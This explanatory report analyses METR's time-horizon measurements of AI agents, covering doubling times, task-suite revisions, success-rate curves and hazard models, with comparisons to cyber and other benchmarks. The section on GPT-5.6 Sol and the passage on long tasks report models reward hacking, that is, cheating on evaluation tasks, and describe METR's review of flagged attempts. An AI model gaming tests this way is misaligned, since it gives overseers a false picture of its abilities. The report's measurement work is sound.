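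The figure since 2023 is fairly strong evidence of a speed-up, because the upper end of its interval on TH1.1 is 161 days, well below 196. The figure since 2024 is weaker evidence because it covers less than two years and METR gave no interval for it. Anyone who picks a starting year after looking at the chart can also find a steep stretch by chance, but that is less of a worry here because other measures also show a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three measures, including METR's time horizon, though all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

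### Why the task mix matters

With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings per year.

Comparing two models shows how this happened. On the old suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings in about 32 months, or one every 5.6 months. Re-estimating the same models on TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised Opus 4.5's to 320, so they are now 6.5 doublings apart, or one every five months. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the largest increase among the re-estimated models.

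METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them, but it considers the new suite better overall. The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 keeps 155 of the original 170, some of them revised. Replacing a modest part of the suite moved the result almost to the edge of the old interval.

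### Horizons before and after the March correction

METR corrected the regularization mistake in its success curves on 3 March 2026. The table combines values from before and after the correction, all from TH1.1.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
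| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | at the limit of METR's reliable range | after |

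In a podcast interview with Lee, Joel Becker of METR recalled the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. This was probably the uncorrected value, since the corrected value of 12 hours is 17% lower and the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A correction of this size affects a short trend more than a long one. If it lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% and left the earlier models unchanged, the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be 5% longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, the doubling time would be 15% longer, or 4.3 months instead of 3.7.

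### Where the suite ran out of tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model, and it had very few for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wrote in her Planned Obsolescence blog post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the data included 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

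The upper end of its confidence interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the fitted curve. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. At one doubling every four months, progress from eight to 20 hours would take more than five months. His colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

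On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the result at roughly 16 hours and described the excitement it caused on social media. A result so close to the limit shows that the model is very strong on these tasks, but not how long its time horizon is.

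Some commentators said that Mythos had broken the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring, because the suite still has plenty of headroom when models must succeed in 80% or 95% of attempts. He is right that the tasks were still useful, since Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the suite's range. But the best-known doubling times are for the 50% horizon, where the suite could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

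METR's measurements are also incomplete. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says that its capacity is limited and that readers should not take the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A trend fitted to record-setting models can therefore omit one of them, or date an advance later than it happened.

### How cheating changes the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

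METR makes six attempts at each task with a new model. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may involve reward hacking, and METR's staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change their scores. These decisions have little effect on the result if a model rarely cheats. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

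A hypothetical example shows how the values can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours each. It solves four honestly, cheats in four and fails in two. For simplicity, assume that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, which is roughly how Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved.

| Scoring of the four cheating attempts | Success rate | Odds of success | 50% horizon |
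|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 11 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 2 | 32 hours |
| As successes | 8 of 10 | 4 | 64 hours |

None of these rules is obviously correct. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as failures underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. The most plausible value lies between the results of the last two rules, but in the example these still range from 11 to 32 hours.

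For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the four-month pace. Two of the three values are far above the 16-hour limit. Adding the model to the chart could therefore make the trend look steeper or flatter depending on the scoring rule, and would show little about the pace of progress.

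### The 2025 trend against later models

The models released after the 2025 study can be used to test its seven-month trend. The calculation below starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in late February 2025 and uses the time until each later model's release, which is a little over 11 months for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Prediction at seven months per doubling | Prediction at four months | METR's measurement |
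|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The seven-month trend falls below all three intervals, while the four-month trend falls inside them. Taken literally, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 3.2 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even the lower end of its interval implies one every 4.7 months.

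The test is less decisive than it looks in the table, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain. If its true horizon was 106 minutes, the upper end of its interval, the seven-month trend predicts 5.5 hours for Opus 4.6, just inside Opus 4.6's interval. But METR would then have to have underestimated Sonnet's horizon and overestimated Opus's, which is unlikely because a suite with too many easy tasks would inflate both estimates. The three results are also far from independent, because METR measured all the models on largely the same tasks.

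Errors in the human times are a more serious possibility. The seven-month prediction for Opus 4.6 would be right if METR's long tasks took people about a quarter of the recorded time and the times for one-hour tasks were correct. An error that large seems improbable, but METR has measured human times for too few long tasks to rule it out. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are better evidence for a faster pace because their horizons are shorter, and more tasks of that length have measured times. The data up to early 2026 therefore make a seven-month doubling time unlikely for the most recent period, but they do not establish whether the new doubling time is three months, four or nearly five.

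### Cotra's forecast and its withdrawal

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this a little because the recent pace might be faster.

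METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Soon afterwards, Cotra wrote that her forecast for the year already felt "much too conservative". She no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours. Although she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, she was persuaded by the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved and by outside examples in which agents had written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). Such projects would take one person weeks or months, although their specifications are unusually precise.

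Cotra also doubted that time horizons would still mean much at this length. One person debugging a failing test cannot easily hand parts of the work to others, because each step depends on the last. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a team usually divides a multi-year project into smaller pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability.

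One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need instead of how long one person would. For METR's tasks so far, the two times have been similar. Cotra expects division of labour to work only partly for AI agents, because it might take two months to split a six-month project into parts that workers could do without knowing anything about the whole. But her argument makes it risky to treat a jump from 40 to 160 hours as the same kind of progress as a jump from one hour to four.

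### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's next suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR presented the TH2 results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models' abilities that could help speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR has thus solved the shortage of long tasks largely by accepting less certain task lengths.

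Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article does not give the starting year for that doubling time, and the TH1.1 results show that the choice of starting year can make a large difference. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. A reader of either article would therefore think the pace had hardly changed.

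The two numbers are reasonably consistent. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a little over 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Growth from one hour to 40 in that time is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. This check is rough because the two horizons come from different task suites, and it is sensitive to the estimated task times. If the tasks that METR counts as a week of work took people only a day, the models would be three doublings apart and the doubling time would be about six months.

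Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, arrived at a similar task length of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, using the past relationship between index points and hours, so his estimate is not a second measurement of how long a task the models can complete.

A horizon of 40 hours would be at the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the 100 hours she guessed a few weeks later. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in early September and the 3.6-month doubling time holds, the best models would reach 100 hours in late January 2027, only about a month later than her revised guess of December. The longer trend she started from would have been off by much more.

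The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is weak evidence against superexponential growth. On TH1.1, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and if doublings had kept getting shorter, the November figure would probably be lower than that. The evidence is weak because the suite changed and the starting year is unknown. For now, a switch from a slower steady rate to a faster one explains the published figures at least as well as a continuing acceleration.

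### Judgment tasks

The November update also includes open-ended tasks whose results a program cannot score. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take a long time to show or have no clear definition. METR's other tasks mostly test the kind of work for which training is most effective, so models' rapid improvement on them might not carry over to research that depends on judgment.

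The models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the best evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a design at this level can apparently still be of no use to METR's staff. The ratings rank designs by quality but don't measure how much better one is than another, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

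Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models did poorly on them. METR's Matt Putz called judgment tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. METR has only a few such tasks so far. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to work that a program can score, and METR has no comparable rate for the judgment that AI research also requires.

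## Success rates above 50 percent and the half-life model

At its 50% horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds. METR notes that when mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. Whether automation of such work follows the doubling trend depends on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on whether that pattern stays the same across models.

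### METR's 80% horizons

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the logistic curve from the 2025 study gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and on a flatter curve it is a smaller fraction. METR first reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites the corrected values from March 2026, which are about 55 and 20 minutes.

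Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on a commercial website, lists values for newer models from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes (32 to 132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
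| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) | 5.6 |

The ranking of the models depends on the chosen success rate. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. In Metavert's table, the 50% horizon ranges from about four to ten times the 80% horizon, although Metavert infers from METR's remarks that this ratio is roughly constant.

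Some of this variation comes from the curve rather than the models. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten a model's curve. METR tested this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

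Cheating inflates the measured success rates on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Removing those attempts would probably lower the strongest models' 50% horizons more than their 80% horizons, narrowing the gap between the two.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

An agent with a true success rate of 99% fails about once in a hundred tasks, so METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length to measure that rate. The whole TH1.1 suite has 228. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time, and they would have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

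METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons had nearly the same doubling times in its 2025 study, 212 and 213 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both horizons come from a curve with only two adjustable parameters. Better performance on long tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon. In its January note, METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. Estimating a 99% horizon from these data therefore requires an assumption about how agents fail.

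### A constant chance of failure

The simplest such assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In survival analysis, this chance is called the hazard rate. It would be constant if a task consisted of many steps in a row and failing any one of them ruined the whole task.

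This explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for the task length t at a given success rate p gives

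t = h × log2(1/p)

For an 80% success rate, log2(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, log2(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

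Ord plotted this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted roughly as well as the logistic curve, which has one more parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes from METR's corrected 50% horizon of 55 minutes, close to the 20 minutes given by METR's logistic curve.

The half-life model fits Opus 4.6 much worse. From a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, which is more than three times METR's estimate of 70 minutes and well outside METR's interval. Noise in the human times accounts for part of the discrepancy. When METR tried to correct for this noise, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes and the 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes, so the half-life model's prediction is then too high by a factor of 1.9. Its predictions are also too high for the other five AI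 models in the table, but four of those five predictions are within METR's intervals.

The model also fails to predict human success rates. METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so they should have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. They succeeded on more than 20%. Ord noticed the mismatch but understated it. His paper predicts 6.25% for 12-hour tasks because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.

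### Hamilton's curves and Ord's retraction

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The shape parameter κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes over the course of a task. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises when κ is greater than 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is less than 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has completed the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute.

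Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the difference looks like this:

| Success rate | Task length at κ = 1 | Task length at κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

A lower shape parameter κ means the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. For Opus 4.6, κ = 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours, still above METR's estimate of 70 minutes but within its interval.

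If the hazard really falls during a task, agents may be failing early because they misunderstood the task, or recovering from later mistakes, rather than simply accumulating errors until they fail. Hamilton read the lower human κ as a sign that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail afterwards, whereas models keep failing at a higher background rate. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. On that reading, scaling up models makes them fail less often but does not help them recover as people do.

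Ord accepted the result within weeks, and withdrew the constant hazard rate on 4 February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still "pretty puzzled" by Opus 4.5. Its long 50% horizon and only average 80% horizon made him expect a κ close to the human one, but its κ was similar to other models'.

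Hamilton's Weibull curve fit better for seven of 14 language models, and METR's logistic curve fit better for the other seven. The two curves are nearly identical between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information is, but diverge at the extremes. Ord calculated that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. He slightly preferred the Weibull as the more plausible account of failure, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

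### Falling hazards or different tasks

A κ below 1 can also occur without any agent becoming less likely to fail as it works. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. In each hour of human time, the agent has a constant 10% chance of failing on an easy task and a constant 60% chance on a hard one.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
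|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65.0% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 39.7% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34.1% | 14% |

The agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy ones. This makes the hazard appear to fall from 35% to 14% when only the averages are shown.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data of this kind can determine how the hazard changes within an individual task. If tasks differ enough, a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task κ of 0.6 or more, including values at which the hazard rises steeply. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with a constant hazard in each, the fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the values of about 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his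 2025 paper, but his retraction does not discuss it.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 66% of the easy two-hour tasks and 3% of the hard ones, or 34.1% on average. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard, it would do so only 23.5% of the time. The 34.1% also equals its success rate in a single attempt at a four-hour task, because with a constant hazard, two two-hour attempts carry the same risk as one four-hour attempt. If the hazard fell within each task, the second half of a four-hour task would be less risky than a second two-hour attempt, and the single-attempt success rate would drop to 34.1% only for tasks longer than four hours. If the hazard rose, it would reach 34.1% at a length below four hours.

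Zhao applied this test to METR's published attempts. If the hazard is constant, the match should occur at twice the task length. For GPT-5 on the old suite, the match occurred at about 1.2 times the length, which points to a rising hazard. Results for the other four leading models on that suite also pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts that METR had started at different times, to rule out shared technical faults. No model's interval lay entirely above two, so the test did not support a falling hazard.

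The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. On TH1.1, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in this stricter way gave the same result. When Zhao used all attempts but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models did. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could mean either that an agent's early errors make later ones more likely or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent.

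To separate these, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths or follow agents step by step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating hazard, with success collapsing within as few as 16 self-chosen steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made models that answer directly more likely to err later, while Qwen3 stayed fairly stable over 100 turns when it reasoned before answering. How the hazard changes during a task may therefore depend on the model and the kind of work.

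Differences between tasks also affect how useful a 99% horizon would be. GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, although these are far longer than any plausible 99% horizon for a randomly chosen task. Someone who could identify such tasks in advance could delegate them safely, but without that knowledge they would have to check everything.

### The doubling time at high reliability

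If the success curve keeps its shape as models improve, the horizon at any higher success rate is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles at the same pace. This holds for all three curves, regardless of how the risk of failure changes during a task. Hamilton's finding that κ does not change systematically with capability gives some support to the assumption of a constant shape, as do the nearly identical doubling times of 2025.

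The newer 80% horizons are too noisy to confirm it. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold, but between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they grew 2.4-fold and 1.4-fold. On OpenAI's own research tasks, according to Naam, the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

It is purely an assumption that the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, and a modest change in the shape parameter κ would make it false. Suppose that κ fell from 0.9 to 0.6, both within the range Hamilton found for the best models, while the 50% horizon grew 16-fold, or four doublings on METR's chart. The 80% horizon would then grow 8.5-fold and the 99% horizon only 1.5-fold.

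Even if the 50% and 99% horizons double at the same rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length much later. On Ord's original model, the lag is 6.1 doublings, which is 3.6 years at seven months per doubling and two years at four months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the lag is 10.2 doublings, or 5.9 and 3.4 years. METR's 2025 trend put month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in about 2030. With these lags, the same trend would put them at 99% between 2033 and 2036.

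## Doubling times in other kinds of task

The doubling times of seven and four months come from METR's suite, which consists mostly of programming tasks. For AI to outperform people at intellectual work in general by 2030, time horizons in other fields also have to grow, and they have to be long enough already to reach that point in time. Measurements outside METR's suite differ more in how long the time horizons are than in how fast they grow, although several cover fields closely related to software.

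### Nine benchmarks compared

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks, including competition mathematics, science questions, video understanding, computer use and driving. It combined the models' results with human completion times, all of which others had already recorded or estimated.

A model's overall score on a benchmark gives a rough estimate of its horizon if the lengths of the tasks are known. Suppose that half the tasks take people two minutes and half take 32 minutes, and that a model's odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. A model with a horizon of eight minutes would solve 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, for a score of 50%. A model that scored 70% would have a horizon of 28 minutes. These estimates depend on an assumption about how steeply success falls with length, so they are less reliable than the horizons METR calculates from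 its own tasks.

The median doubling time across the nine benchmarks was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Over five years, a doubling time of 17 months gives 12-fold growth, and one of 2.5 months gives nearly 17 million-fold growth. METR describes the trends in other domains as similar to the one in software, which is fair for the median but not for the slowest benchmark.

The horizons themselves differed even more. The horizon for computer use, where a model operates a desktop through its screen, was roughly a hundred times shorter than the horizon for software. A factor of a hundred is 6.6 doublings, so a field that far behind software would reach any given task length more than two years later if its horizon doubled every four months, and more than nine years later if it doubled every 17 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several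 orders of magnitude. So even if horizons in every field doubled as fast as in software, AI would reach day-long tasks years earlier in some fields than in others.

The nine benchmarks are also a poor sample of intellectual work. METR could only include tests for which it could find or estimate how long humans take, and people build such tests mainly for problems with a clear right answer.

### Tasks whose length doesn't predict their difficulty

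A time horizon only makes sense if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Questions about videos don't meet this condition, because models do about as well on hour-long videos as on short clips, even though the long ones take people far more time. *Where's my ten minute AGI* similarly points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

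On a benchmark where success hardly falls with task length, small changes in the score produce large changes in the horizon, so a doubling time calculated from those horizons has little meaning. If β, the steepness of METR's success curve, is 1, a model's improvement from 50% to 55% at a given task length makes its horizon 22% longer. If β is 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon more than seven times as long.

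METR's own suite has a milder version of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on its 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

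This weakens some of the evidence for a speed-up in 2024, when the best models went from about six minutes to about 39 minutes, mostly within the easy stretch. It does not explain the growth since then from one hour to about 12 hours, which is outside that stretch.

### Cybersecurity

The longest official series outside METR comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, for example by taking apart a compiled program to see how it works. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate how long the rest would take. It fits an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the most capable models in each period.

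AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what all of them can do. It may also understate the rate of progress, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from a higher limit.

In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The government published this figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calls the change an acceleration, but part of it could come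 from the choice of starting date, since the newer estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If it was typical of its time, a doubling every 4.7 months would give about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks above eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Because the models failed so few tasks, AISI could not tell how long their horizons were, and it gave no new doubling time that includes them. It was unclear to AISI whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

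They also did well on a harder test, in which a model has to attack a simulated company network over many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The networks were small and undefended, so AISI does not claim that the results carry over to real, defended systems.

A second series, on offensive cyber tasks, supports the general picture. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to these tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a limit of two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on its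 own suite, so the model's cyber horizon was roughly two doublings shorter, though some of the gap may be due to the token limit.

When AISI applied its 80% standard to METR's data, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months for the period since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. The agreement makes a measurement error specific to METR less likely. It is weaker evidence that other kinds of task follow the same trend, because breaking into software draws on many of the same skills as writing it, and METR's suite already contains some cybersecurity tasks.

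### Horizons from guessed human times

*WeirdML time horizons* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, such as identifying a shape from a scatter of points, some of which are noise. The benchmark's creator had no money to pay people to solve the problems, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem.

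On these estimates, the 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

The estimates were probably too high. For three of the problems, the creator had written down guesses before looking at the models' answers, and these were about a third of the estimates at the 25% score and an eighth at 95%. Scaling all the times to match divides every horizon by three to eight, which would put Opus 4.6 at between five and 13 hours. It also lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, because the correction is larger for harder results. However, one person's guesses about three problems are weak evidence.

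The benchmark also shows that tasks taking people the same time can differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching 90% or 95% than for reaching 25% or 50%. The post suggests this is because one result may require a lot of routine code and another a single clever idea, and a model has a much larger advantage over people in the first case.

WeirdML is a useful check on METR's slope, and its doubling time lies between METR's older and newer figures. It adds little evidence about other fields because all 17 of its problems are machine learning tasks.

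### Answers without written reasoning

The Think Fast study measured how well models answer without writing out intermediate steps, on benchmarks that include arithmetic, logic puzzles, chess problems and science questions. Most of the tests allow only a single token for the answer.

The 50% horizons are much shorter than on METR's suite. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a horizon of three minutes, with an interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The study's median forecast, based on the trend up to that month, was that the best models would exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by 2030. Growth from seven to 30 minutes in two years means a doubling roughly every 11 months.

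In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. If so, Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may have reached the level forecast for 2030. Taken literally, the estimate means that the horizon doubled two to four times in the less than five months since GPT-5.5.

It is easier to show that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 than to measure by how much. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. On the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 55%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5.

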